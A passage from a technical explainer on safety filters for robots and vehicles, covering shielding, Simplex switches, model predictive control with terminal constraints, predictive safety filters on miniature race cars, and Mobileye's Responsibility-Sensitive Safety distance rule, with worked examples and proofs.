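| Highway: steps under primary control | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | yes | yes | yes |

In the hallway, the barrier filter and shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper also sent it there on the first pass, but then let it leave for the goal, which was also a safe place to wait. On the highway, the barrier filter and shielding made the car change lanes although nothing was in its way, because they were keeping open an escape route that crossed the neighbouring lane.

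The highway result depends heavily on the choice of fallback. If nothing was close behind, braking in the car's own clear lane might have passed the check throughout. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that checks several fallbacks in parallel, including the primary controller's behaviour. If the filter selects that behaviour as safe, it leaves the command unchanged. However, safety beyond the simulated period would also require the primary controller's path to end in an invariant set.

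The differences are large, but each figure is an average of only five simulated trials, all with the same arrangement of obstacles on the highway. Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, also co-wrote the comparison.

Gatekeeper's longer search also relies more on predictions of how obstacles will move. In the hallway, shielding needed predictions of the obstacle's position up to 12.1 s ahead, and gatekeeper up to 22 s. If the obstacle moved 10% faster than predicted, its predicted position would be off by 3.6 m after 12.1 s and by 6.6 m after 22 s. Allowing for that error would block some of the actions that the longer search otherwise permits.

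Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In the hallway, the original gatekeeper search took about 11 ms per check, compared with 1.3 ms for shielding. Running the candidates in parallel cut the gatekeeper time to 1.3 ms.

### Making progress during a recovery

How much a failed check hurts performance also depends on what the machine does next. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept Bastani's check but changed the response. When the check fails, a planner looks five steps ahead for the actions that make the most progress on the task. This keeps the original guarantee because the planner uses only states from which the original fallback would still work, and that fallback acts if the planner finds no suitable actions.

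They measure the loss by *recovery regret*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, k(s))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(s)$ is 1 if the check fails in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the machine could still earn from $s$, and $Q^*(s,k(s))$ is the most it could earn if it first carried out the fallback's command $k(s)$. The average is over the states the machine visits. A fallback that brakes in front of an obstacle has high regret if the machine could have steered around it.

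The primary controllers were neural networks that learned by trial and error. Averaged across eight tasks with moving obstacles, the check failed about 90 times per attempt with plain shielding and 21 times with the planner. (The paper's text gives 124 and 25, which do not match its results for each task.) In the hardest task, two rotating walls with small openings surrounded the goal. Plain shielding kept pushing the robot back from the first opening, and in most runs the network never learned to get through. With the planner, the network could imitate the planner's successful moves, so it triggered the check less often as training went on.

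The method assumes an exact model of the machine and its surroundings. Planning also averaged 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code, which would be too slow for the cart's 0.1 s control period.

### A racing car with a fixed lookahead

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a Simplex switch intervened on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, a program calculated boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second if the primary controller's current command stayed the same. It did the same for the other cars, assuming they would keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touched a wall, a cone or another car's boxes, a safety controller took over. The primary controller regained control after 1.5 s of consistently safe commands.

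The safety controller steered towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if anything came within half a metre. Musau and colleagues did not verify it, because they wanted to study the switch.

In simulation, one primary controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. At 0.5 m/s, the program classed 80–98% of the network's commands as safe, depending on the number of cars and obstacles. At 1.5 m/s, it classed 19–38% as safe. The switch eliminated collisions for a simpler controller that followed the centre line, and reduced them for the network. But in two of the set-ups at 0.5 m/s, a third controller, which steered towards gaps, never collided without the switch and collided in every run with it. Musau and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is that the safety controller drove more slowly than the other cars, which travelled at 0.5 m/s.

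Lengthening the one-second lookahead eliminated all collisions in later tests, but the safety controller then ran much more often. The program never simulates the fallback. It assumes the primary controller's current command continues, so a longer lookahead gives the simulated car more time to hit something. The earlier result, that a longer fallback horizon enlarges the recoverable set, still holds because simulating the fallback for longer gives the machine more time to stop.

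No single lookahead of this kind works for every speed. For a cart moving at a steady 20 m/s, a lookahead of 2.6 s gives the correct limit of 52 m from the wall. At 10 m/s, the same lookahead blocks the cart 26 m from the wall, although 13.5 m would be enough. At 30 m/s, it lets the cart get as close as 78 m, although the cart needs 115.5 m.

Simulating the primary controller's later commands would be more accurate, but Musau and colleagues point out that simulating a network that steers from images would require realistic images of places the car has not reached yet. Gatekeeper has the same problem with any primary controller that cannot supply a plan.

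### What shrinks the recoverable set

If the check blocks a safe action because the fallback or model is poor, a better search cannot make that action available. The table shows how close to the wall the cart can get before the one-period check stops it from holding 20 m/s.

| Fallback and model | Check passes from |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s², exact model | 52.0 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s², acceleration uncertain by 0.5 m/s² | 59.4 m |
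| Brakes at 2 m/s², exact model | 102.0 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s², fallback horizon of 2 s | never |

The racing study measured the effect of a coarse model over more than 6,000 one-minute runs. The neural network drove 80% of the time when the program had the car's exact position and treated its model as exact. It drove 45% of the time when the program allowed for errors of 30% in the model's parameters. When the program also had to estimate the car's position from its sensors and allowed for parameter errors of 45%, the network drove less than 2% of the time, because the boxes had grown so large that they almost always touched something.

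Bastani tested how the fallback horizon affected a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to the right. With a horizon of zero, the cart could use only states from which a stabilising controller was already certain to keep the pole up, and it hardly moved. With a horizon of 100 steps and a second network trained to bring the cart to rest, it travelled much farther, though not as far as with the unshielded primary controller. Both shielded versions kept the pole within its limits in every run, including runs five times as long as those used to train the primary controller. The unshielded controller also kept the pole within its limits in the shorter runs, but it spent almost none of its time in safe states in the longer ones.

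## Model predictive control and the constraint on where a plan must end

The filters described so far stand between a primary controller and the machine. *Model predictive control* (MPC) builds the check into the primary controller. At each control step, an optimiser plans the machine's next few steps to do as well as possible on some measure, such as progress or fuel use, without breaking any limit. The machine carries out only the first step of the plan, then the controller measures the new state and plans again.

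Replanning corrects many errors, but replanning alone does not make the machine safe. A plan can respect every limit through its last step and still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

Take a trolley on a straight track, $p$ metres from its starting point and moving at $v$ metres per second. Once a second the controller chooses an acceleration $u$ of at most 1 m/s² in either direction, so a second later

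$$p' = p + v + 0.5u, \qquad v' = v + u.$$

The trolley must not pass 10 m. It starts at rest, and the controller always picks the two-second plan with the farthest predicted position.

| Time | Position | Speed | Plan | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | accelerate twice | 2 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 1 m/s | accelerate twice | 4.5 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 2 m/s | accelerate twice | 8 m |
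| 3 s | 4.5 m | 3 m/s | coast, then brake | 10 m |
| 4 s | 7.5 m | 3 m/s | none exists | |

Every plan obeyed the limit, but at 4 seconds the trolley can no longer stop in time. Even under full braking, it reaches 10 m one second later, still moving at 2 m/s, and stops at 12 m.

The fatal step comes at 3 seconds, when the trolley could still stop at 9 m. Several plans reach exactly 10 m, and this controller picks the one that brakes latest. Braking at 2/3 m/s² and then accelerating would score just as well and leave room to stop, but nothing in the controller's instructions favours it.

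### Requiring each plan to end at rest

Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000) gave the standard account of the remedy in *Constrained model predictive control*. The remedy adds a *terminal constraint* to the optimisation, which requires the last state of every plan to lie in a terminal set. For the trolley, the simplest terminal set is "at rest, no farther than 10 m".

With this condition, the first plan is to accelerate for one second and brake for the next. The first second takes the trolley to 0.5 m at 1 m/s. From there, the plan that takes it farthest and still ends at rest is to coast for a second and then brake, so the trolley coasts. Replanning gives the same result every second until the trolley reaches 9.5 m, where it brakes and stops at 10 m, 11 seconds after it started.

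The terminal constraint keeps the trolley safe at any horizon, but a longer horizon lets it travel faster. With plans of $N$ seconds it can travel at up to $N-1$ m/s, because it needs the remaining $N-1$ seconds to brake. Three-second plans cut the trip from 11 seconds to 7, and no controller with the same motor could make the trip in less than 6.3 seconds.

A larger terminal set also allows higher speeds. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) rejects the requirement that every plan end in a complete stop as too restrictive for a car, and instead lets plans end in any state from which maximum braking would still stop the car safely. If the trolley's plans may end wherever $p + v^2/2 \le 10$, two-second plans are enough for it to reach 3 m/s.

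A larger terminal set usually depends on the surroundings. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a set computed in advance for one arrangement of obstacles may not be valid in another, so a robot in unfamiliar surroundings has to construct the set as it moves.

### Why a valid plan always remains

The terminal constraint works because it gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

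Let $x' = f(x,u)$ be the machine's next state, given its current state $x$ and command $u$. Let $S$ be the safe set, $U$ the set of permitted commands and $T \subseteq S$ the terminal set. The *terminal controller* $\kappa$ is a simple rule that keeps the machine in $T$. For every $x$ in $T$, the command $\kappa(x)$ is in $U$ and the next state $f(x,\kappa(x))$ is in $T$. For a trolley at rest, $\kappa(x)$ is zero acceleration.

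*Theorem.* If a valid $N$-step plan exists at the start and the machine moves exactly as the model predicts, then a valid plan exists at every step.

*Proof.* Let the current plan consist of the commands $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and pass through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, where $x_N \in T$. The machine carries out $u_0$ and arrives at $x_1$. Drop $u_0$ from the plan and append the terminal controller's command:

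$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1},\ \kappa(x_N).$$

This new plan passes through $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which the old plan already showed to be safe, and ends at $f(x_N, \kappa(x_N))$. The appended command is permitted, and the new final state is in $T$, because that is what $\kappa$ guarantees. So the new plan is valid, and the result follows by induction. ∎

The trapped trolley's last plan ended at 10 m with the trolley still moving at 2 m/s. No permitted command could extend that plan, so the proof fails at the step that extends it.

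The optimiser can use the shifted plan as its starting guess and look for a better one. If it runs out of time, the machine can carry out the shifted plan, much as Black-Box Simplex uses its stored commands.

### Tightening the limits to allow for disturbances

The proof assumes that the machine arrives exactly at $x_1$. If wind or a slope can add up to 0.1 m/s² of acceleration that the model lacks, a trolley whose plan is to stop at exactly 10 m may pass the limit.

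The usual way to handle this error is to plan with *tightened constraints*, which are stricter than the real ones by a margin large enough to cover the error. If the trolley followed its plan without correction, the error could reach 0.2 m after two seconds and 5 m after ten. On a 10 m track, a margin of 5 m would leave little room for a long plan.

Feedback keeps the margin small. Let $e_p$ and $e_v$ be the trolley's deviations from its planned position and speed, and let the controller add the correction $-e_p - 1.5e_v$ to each planned command. A push of 0.1 m/s² lasting one second leaves the trolley 5 cm ahead of its plan and 0.1 m/s too fast. A second later it is still 5 cm ahead but 0.1 m/s too slow, and a second after that both deviations are zero. So the deviations at any step depend only on the last two pushes, which together can move the trolley at most 10 cm from its planned position.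 The corrections never exceed 0.3 m/s².

The planner can therefore use a position limit of 9.9 m and planned accelerations of up to 0.7 m/s², leaving the rest for corrections. Each new plan starts from the state the old plan predicted, so the shift argument holds exactly for the planned path. The real trolley stays within a *tube* around that path, 10 cm to either side. Reserving this margin lowers the speed that a trolley with two-second plans can plan for from 1 m/s to 0.7 m/s.

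All of this depends on the bound of 0.1 m/s². When engineers estimate such a bound from data, the guarantee usually becomes statistical. *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) tightens its limits by a bound on the prediction error and proves that valid plans continue to exist with at least a chosen probability. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) offers either a terminal set that is invariant with a chosen level of confidence or a more conservative one that restores the deterministic guarantee but admits fewer plans.

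The controller also needs a bound on how obstacles move. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) assumes that an obstacle never comes much closer to the vehicle than the controller predicted one step earlier. A driver who swerves can violate that assumption.

### What soft constraints give up

An optimiser that finds no valid plan returns no command, which is a problem when the machine is moving. Engineers often avoid this by making some constraints *soft*. They replace the limit $p \le 10$ with $p \le 10 + s$, where the *slack* $s \ge 0$ measures how far the plan exceeds the limit. They then add a penalty for slack to the quantity the optimiser minimises.

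Each metre past the limit adds a metre of predicted progress to the trolley's plan, so the penalty for a metre of slack must outweigh the reward for a metre of progress. Otherwise, overrunning the limit would improve the plan's score. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that in convex problems a sufficiently large linear penalty is *exact*, meaning that the plan breaks the limit only when every possible plan would.

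Even an exact penalty cannot prevent a collision when the trolley has too little room to stop. At 7.5 m and 3 m/s, the soft version of the trolley's planner returns a plan with 1.5 m of slack, and the trolley brakes to rest at 12 m. This is better than having no command, but the trolley still hits anything standing at 10 m. If the terminal constraint is the soft one, the trolley can again reach a state from which it cannot stop in time, because the planner may accept plans that do not end at rest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, adds that slack relaxes only the constraint it is attached to, so other hard limits can still prevent the optimiser from finding a plan.

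In *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025), a lower-level controller's slack identifies the combinations of state and target that the controller cannot handle, so that a higher-level planner can avoid them.

Researchers who soften constraints on real robots often add a margin to compensate. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) softened its collision limits for hardware tests and slightly increased the required distance between robots, and the robots did not collide. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) keeps the limits hard. Its optimiser tries to meet the limits with an added margin, but the vehicle accepts a plan that misses the margin if it still respects the real limits. The vehicle solves a separate problem to compute a stopping manoeuvre.

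### A predictive safety filter on miniature race cars

MPC can also guard another controller. A *predictive safety filter* uses the same constraints as MPC but a different objective. It looks for the valid plan whose first command is closest to the primary controller's command $u_p$:

$$\min_{(u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})\, \in\, \mathcal{P}(x)} \|u_0 - u_p\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains every valid $N$-step plan from the present state $x$, meaning every plan that uses only permitted commands, stays in $S$ and ends in $T$.

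If some valid plan begins with $u_p$, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest command that begins one. Suppose the trolley is at 4.5 m, moving at 3 m/s, and its primary controller commands full acceleration. A filter with four-second plans changes this to braking at 2/3 m/s², the gentlest braking that still lets the trolley stop by 10 m.

Bastani's shielding simulates one fixed fallback manoeuvre, whereas this filter searches all manoeuvres of the same length. Given the same lookahead and terminal set, a valid plan therefore exists for every command that shielding accepts, and often for others, such as commands that leave room to steer around an obstacle but not to brake in front of it. However, as Schoellig and colleagues note, the search for this plan is a nonconvex problem when the machine is nonlinear, and an optimiser can fail to solve such a problem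 even when a solution exists.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the method on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide (*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, 2021). Cameras measured the car's position and heading, and a laptop solved the filter's optimization problem 80 times a second. Each plan had 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds of driving. The model included how tyres lose grip as they slip sideways, because a race car spends much of its time near the limit of its grip.

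The terminal set consisted of states close to steady driving along the centre line, from which a simple steering and throttle rule could keep the car on the track, so it did not require the car to stop. Tearle and colleagues computed the set with linear matrix inequalities, much as Simplex designers compute the slider's ellipse. To get one ellipse and one rule for the whole track, they imposed the conditions at 21 curvatures, from a left-hand bend with a 40 cm radius to a right-hand bend of the same radius.

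Those conditions apply to a linear approximation of the car. To test the ellipse on the nonlinear model, Tearle and colleagues ran an optimiser 1,000 times from random starting points, searching for a state and curvature from which the car would leave the ellipse, and found none. This is good evidence that the set is invariant on a bend of constant curvature, but such a search can miss a violation. The set also may not be invariant where one bend meets the next, since the steady state changes there. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the car handled these transitions in practice.

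In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick, and the filter left sensible commands almost unchanged. When the driver then deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall, the filter corrected both steering and throttle. The car stayed on the track for the whole recorded lap.

In the second, the primary controller was a small neural network trained to imitate an expert MPC racing controller. Its inputs were the car's state and the curvature of the next 1.5 m of track. Between rounds of driving, the expert labelled the states the network had visited with the commands it would have given, and the network was retrained on the enlarged data. In the first round, the network's commands would have cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fifth, the network drove close to the expert's line with almost no major interventions. The filter let the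 network train on the physical car from the start, without a person to catch its mistakes.

The experiments show that the filter can run fast enough for a car at the limit of its grip, but they are not a strict test of the theorem. Tearle and colleagues made both the track edges and the terminal constraint soft so that the optimiser would always return a command. They also did not tighten the limits on the plans to allow for model error. The published results are plots of individual runs, with no failure rate.

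A later filter inspired by this one left out the terminal set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues simulated a car that learned to drift, or slide sideways through bends under control. The filter planned ten steps ahead and was meant to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path. It reduced the trained car's average distance from the path by 26%, but early in training the car still strayed more than 5 m in some attempts, even though the filter was changing its commands heavily.

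The missing terminal set may have contributed, since nothing guaranteed that a valid plan would remain after the filter's ten steps. But the filter's model was also crude, treating the car's speed, sideways slip and rate of turn as constant throughout each plan. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the filter could be omitted after training when computing time is short. It would then no longer protect the car from commands the network had not learned to avoid.

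Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, moved the planning to design time. They trained a neural network to approximate the set of states from which a car can stay on an oval track, concentrating the training data on paths that barely stay on it. The filter assists a human driver near the limit of the tyres' grip and takes about 3 ms per decision. It needs no terminal set while driving, but its protection depends on the accuracy of the network's approximation.

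### Leaving out the terminal constraint

Many practical MPC controllers have no terminal constraint because a good terminal set is hard to design and a simple one makes the machine slow. Omitting the constraint is sound if the horizon is long enough for every dangerous state to appear in the plan while the machine can still avoid it.

On the 10 m track, three-second plans are long enough for the trolley to brake in time without a terminal constraint, though it goes about 10 cm past the limit between two of the planner's once-per-second position checks. On a 40 m track, the same controller reaches 7 m/s by 24.5 m and can no longer stop before the limit. Without a terminal constraint, the horizon has to cover the time the trolley needs to brake from the highest speed it can reach. Adding the constraint means that a horizon that is too short makes the trolley slow instead of making it crash.

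The required horizon is easy to calculate for the trolley, but nobody knows it for most nonlinear machines, and planning over a horizon that is certainly long enough may take too long. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier theorems on the subject. One showed that a sufficiently long horizon brings the machine to its target, but it guaranteed that plans would stay valid only if the machine could remain in the safe set from every state in it. The trolley's safe set doesn't meet this condition, because it includes the state at 10 m and 2 m/s. Another theorem removed the condition but typically needed very long horizons.

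Perez and colleagues instead add heavily weighted extra steps to the end of each plan. Let $V_M(x)$ be the lowest possible cost of the next $M$ steps from state $x$, and let $\Omega$ be a region around the target where $V_M \le \beta$. In this region, a controller that plans $M$ steps ahead reduces $V_M$ at each step by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that step's cost. Their controller minimises the cost of $N$ steps plus $\lambda$ times the cost of $M$ more, with $\lambda \ge 1/\alpha$.

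They prove that if the best plan is outside $\Omega$ after $N$ steps, it was never inside. Let $d$ be the lowest cost of any step taken outside $\Omega$. Such a plan then costs at least $Nd$ for its first $N$ steps and more than $\lambda\beta$ for its tail. Therefore, if

$$\text{cost of the best plan} \le Nd + \lambda\beta,$$

the plan must be in $\Omega$ after $N$ steps, although no constraint requires it. The region $\Omega$ then serves as the terminal set, and the shift argument goes through. An engineer can test whether a starting state is covered simply by comparing the cost of its plan with this number.

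In the paper's example, with $N = 10$ and $M = 6$, raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 10,000 steadily enlarged the certified region. That region can never be larger than the one an explicit terminal constraint on $\Omega$ would give with the same $N$, so the benefit is a simpler design. Performance may suffer, since the simplest bound allows the machine's total cost to be up to $\lambda$ times the best possible. The proof also assumes an exact model.

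In *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, Schulze Darup and Cannon use a terminal set and cost to calculate how long the horizon must be once the controller drops the terminal constraint. Dropping the constraint simplifies the online problem, but engineers still have to design the terminal set.

*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every MPC controller of a linear machine, whether it brings the machine to its target from every starting state. The result holds even if the limits on commands are soft. Engineers can still prove that particular controllers are stable, for example by using terminal conditions.

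Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, compared controllers with and without terminal constraints on a simulated robot arm with four moving joints. The arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. They ran each controller from the same 400 starting positions and counted a run as failed if the arm hit an obstacle or a joint limit. With no terminal constraint and a horizon of 15 steps, or 75 ms, almost 70% of the runs failed. When every plan had to end at rest, none failed, but with a horizon of 45 steps the quantity being minimized, which combined distance from the target and effort, was more than 30% above the optimum.

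They also tried a larger terminal set, learned by a neural network from 600,000 examples of the fastest motions from which the arm could still stop. This reduced the excess cost to between 15% and 18%. But a learned set is not exactly invariant. For about 0.9% of the states they sampled near its boundary, the solver found no way to stay in the set at the next step, so the terminal controller that the proof assumes may not exist.

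Their most successful response was to stop relying on the plan's last step alone. If the old plan entered the learned set at step 45, the next plan must enter it at step 44, which is still possible because the arm has moved only one step along the old plan. A soft constraint encourages the new plan to end in the set as well. Whenever it does, the deadline for entering the set moves back towards the end of the plan. If the deadline arrives, the arm follows a separately computed manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. This *safe abort* requires only that the arm be able to stop from every state in the set, a weaker condition than invariance.

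This controller failed in less than 2% of runs when the safety margin on the learned speed limits was above 30%. At horizons of up to 30 steps, this controller and two related designs with a safe abort failed less often than a controller with only a soft terminal constraint. Some failures remained because the learned set could still include states from which the arm could not stop, and because the optimiser ran only one iteration per control step.

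Lunardi and colleagues then ran the controller on a real six-joint arm that followed a box in a person's hand. The person moved the box towards obstacles, and the arm stayed within its limits. Friction in the joints was too high for reliable feedback, so each new plan started from the previous prediction instead of the measured position. The arm's built-in controller had to keep the arm close to the plan, and no tube bounded the gap between the planned and actual motion.

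## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a checkable distance rule for driving

A self-driving car's controller cannot command other drivers and can only partly predict what they will do. If a car in the middle lane of a motorway has other cars in front, behind and on both sides, and they all close in, it cannot escape by steering or braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car required to avoid it would have to stay parked.

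All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. They proposed a weaker but achievable guarantee that a car will never cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. They called the rule Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers could not drive at all if they allowed for the worst that everyone else might do, so they assume a reasonable worst case, which RSS defines with numbers.

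Mobileye's researchers wanted a proof of safety because road testing could not establish it. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator that matches reality for one driving program may still fail to predict how people react to an odd manoeuvre by another.

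RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The mathematical version had to agree with how people assign blame, and it had to let the car drive normally. A rule that never let a car inconvenience anyone would prevent normal driving, because the car could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody behind had to slow down. Engineers also had to be able to check that a car obeyed the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term "butterfly effects" for cases where a seemingly innocent action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault. If such effects were possible, checking an action would require a long forecast, so the researchers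 chose definitions that rule them out. These definitions support an induction like the one for the cart: a car that is safe now, and responds correctly when a situation becomes dangerous, will still be safe later.

### The safe following distance

Two cars share a single lane, and neither ever reverses. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake at any moment, at up to $b_f$. The rear car has a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder until it stops.

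In the worst case the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ during the response time and $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ while braking. The front car covers $v_f^2/2b_f$ before it stops. The rear car must start far enough back to absorb the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ \ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

This compares only the cars' stopping positions, so we still need to show that the cars do not touch before they stop. Suppose $b_r < b_f$, so the front car brakes harder. If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars are at rest. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

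In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of the rule, Hasuo (2022) quotes example values from a calibration study: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car covers 9.1 m before it responds and 117.0 m while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 m. The safe distance is the difference, 69.9 m, or about 2.3 seconds of driving at that speed.

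Most of that distance is needed because the rule assumes the rear car brakes comfortably while the front car makes an emergency stop. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 11.4 m would be enough, but its passengers would have a much rougher ride whenever the front car braked hard.

### The proper response and its proof

A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. As soon as it becomes dangerous, the rear car must begin the *proper response*. For the first $\rho$ seconds, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not move while the gap is still too small.

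*Theorem.* Suppose that the rear car starts at a safe distance and always makes the proper response, that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than $b_f$, and that $b_r < b_f$. Then the rear car never hits the front car.

*Proof.* We divide the drive into safe and dangerous stretches. During a safe stretch, the gap is at least $d_{\min}$, and the cars cannot touch unless the situation first becomes dangerous.

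When a dangerous stretch begins, the gap equals $d_{\min}$, which is enough to prevent a collision in the worst case, where the rear car accelerates for the full response time and then brakes at only $b_r$ while the front car brakes at $b_f$ throughout. At every moment, the real rear car is no farther forward than in the worst case, and the real front car is no farther back. The cars therefore do not collide before the gap becomes safe or the rear car stops. Once stopped, the rear car cannot run into the front car, and it may move again only when the gap is safe.

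Each dangerous stretch thus ends without a collision, and the next stretch of driving begins at a safe distance. The result follows by induction over the stretches. ∎

In the terms used for the cart, the proper response is the fallback manoeuvre and the safe distance marks the edge of the recoverable set. Here, though, the recoverable set assumes a limit on how hard the front car brakes. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance would rise from 69.9 m to 81.1 m. A rear car that started 69.9 m behind and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car at about 9.5 m/s. Braking at 4.5 m/s² would prevent the collision, so a car that can brake harder than its planned minimum has some protection if the front car exceeds the assumed limit.

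### A machine-checked proof

People make mistakes in proofs like this one, especially when the traffic is complicated. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, therefore checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. Their model is a loop in which the controller chooses any accelerations that the rule allows and the cars then move for up to $\rho$ seconds.

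To prove something about a loop that may run for ever, one needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. With the rear car at $x_1$ moving at $v_1$ and the front car at $x_2$ moving at $v_2$, theirs is

$$x_1 \le x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1 + \frac{v_1^2}{2b_r} \le x_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{2b_f}.$$

(The paper prints $v_1$ in both fractions, evidently a misprint.) The second part means that the rear car's stopping point is no farther along the road than the front car's. Braking preserves this because the rear car's stopping point does not move forward if it brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car's does not move back if it brakes at $b_f$ or less. When the gap is safe, the rear car may drive freely for $\rho$ seconds because the safe distance already includes the worst it can do in that time.

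Strauss and Mitsch also proved that this distance is the smallest safe one under these assumptions, because some permitted behaviour ends in a collision if the cars start any closer. They also proved both results for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. They did not prove them for sideways motion, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without first coming to rest, which their method for the other cases does not handle directly.

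A monitor derived from the verified model compares a running controller with the rule. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough that braking could have prevented the collision that followed.

### A collision halfway through braking

These proofs depend on the condition $b_r < b_f$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it in their proof but omit it from the statement they prove. Elsewhere they suggest giving automated cars a higher $b_r$ than human drivers because automated cars can brake more effectively. A higher $b_r$ makes the condition easier to violate.

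Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear vehicle brakes harder than the one in front. Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows a lorry at 20 m/s, the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The car stops in 56.25 m and the lorry in 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m. But the car starts out 10 m/s faster and takes 2.5 s to slow to the lorry's speed. In that time it would close a gap of 12.5 m, so a car that started 6.25 m behind would hit the lorry.

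Starting 6.25 m behind the lorry, the car would therefore hit it after about 0.7 s, while still going 7 m/s faster than the lorry. The formula does not detect the collision because, in the calculation, the car passes through the lorry, gets 6.25 m ahead of it and comes to rest exactly level with the lorry's rear bumper.

Their correction adds a second distance for cases in which the rear car brakes better and is still the faster one after the response time. Combined into one expression, it is

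$$d_{\text{mid}} = (v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac12(a+b_f)\rho^2 + \frac{\big(v_r - v_f + (a+b_f)\rho\big)^2}{2(b_r - b_f)}.$$

The first two terms are the distance lost during the response time, and the last is the distance lost from then until the speeds match. The car must keep the larger of $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\text{mid}}$, which in this example is 12.5 m. If the lorry would stop before the speeds matched, the original formula is correct and the new one gives a larger distance than necessary.

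Engineers could also keep the original formula and assume that the lorry brakes as well as the car. That is safe, but the car would have to stay 31.25 m behind. The correction matters most to designers who want an automated car to follow a lorry more closely because the lorry has weaker brakes. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the study, and one of its authors worked there.

### Junctions, pedestrians and the contract between drivers

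On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance the same way, by assuming that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that were travelling side by side must stop moving towards each other, while a car that was closing in from behind must brake.

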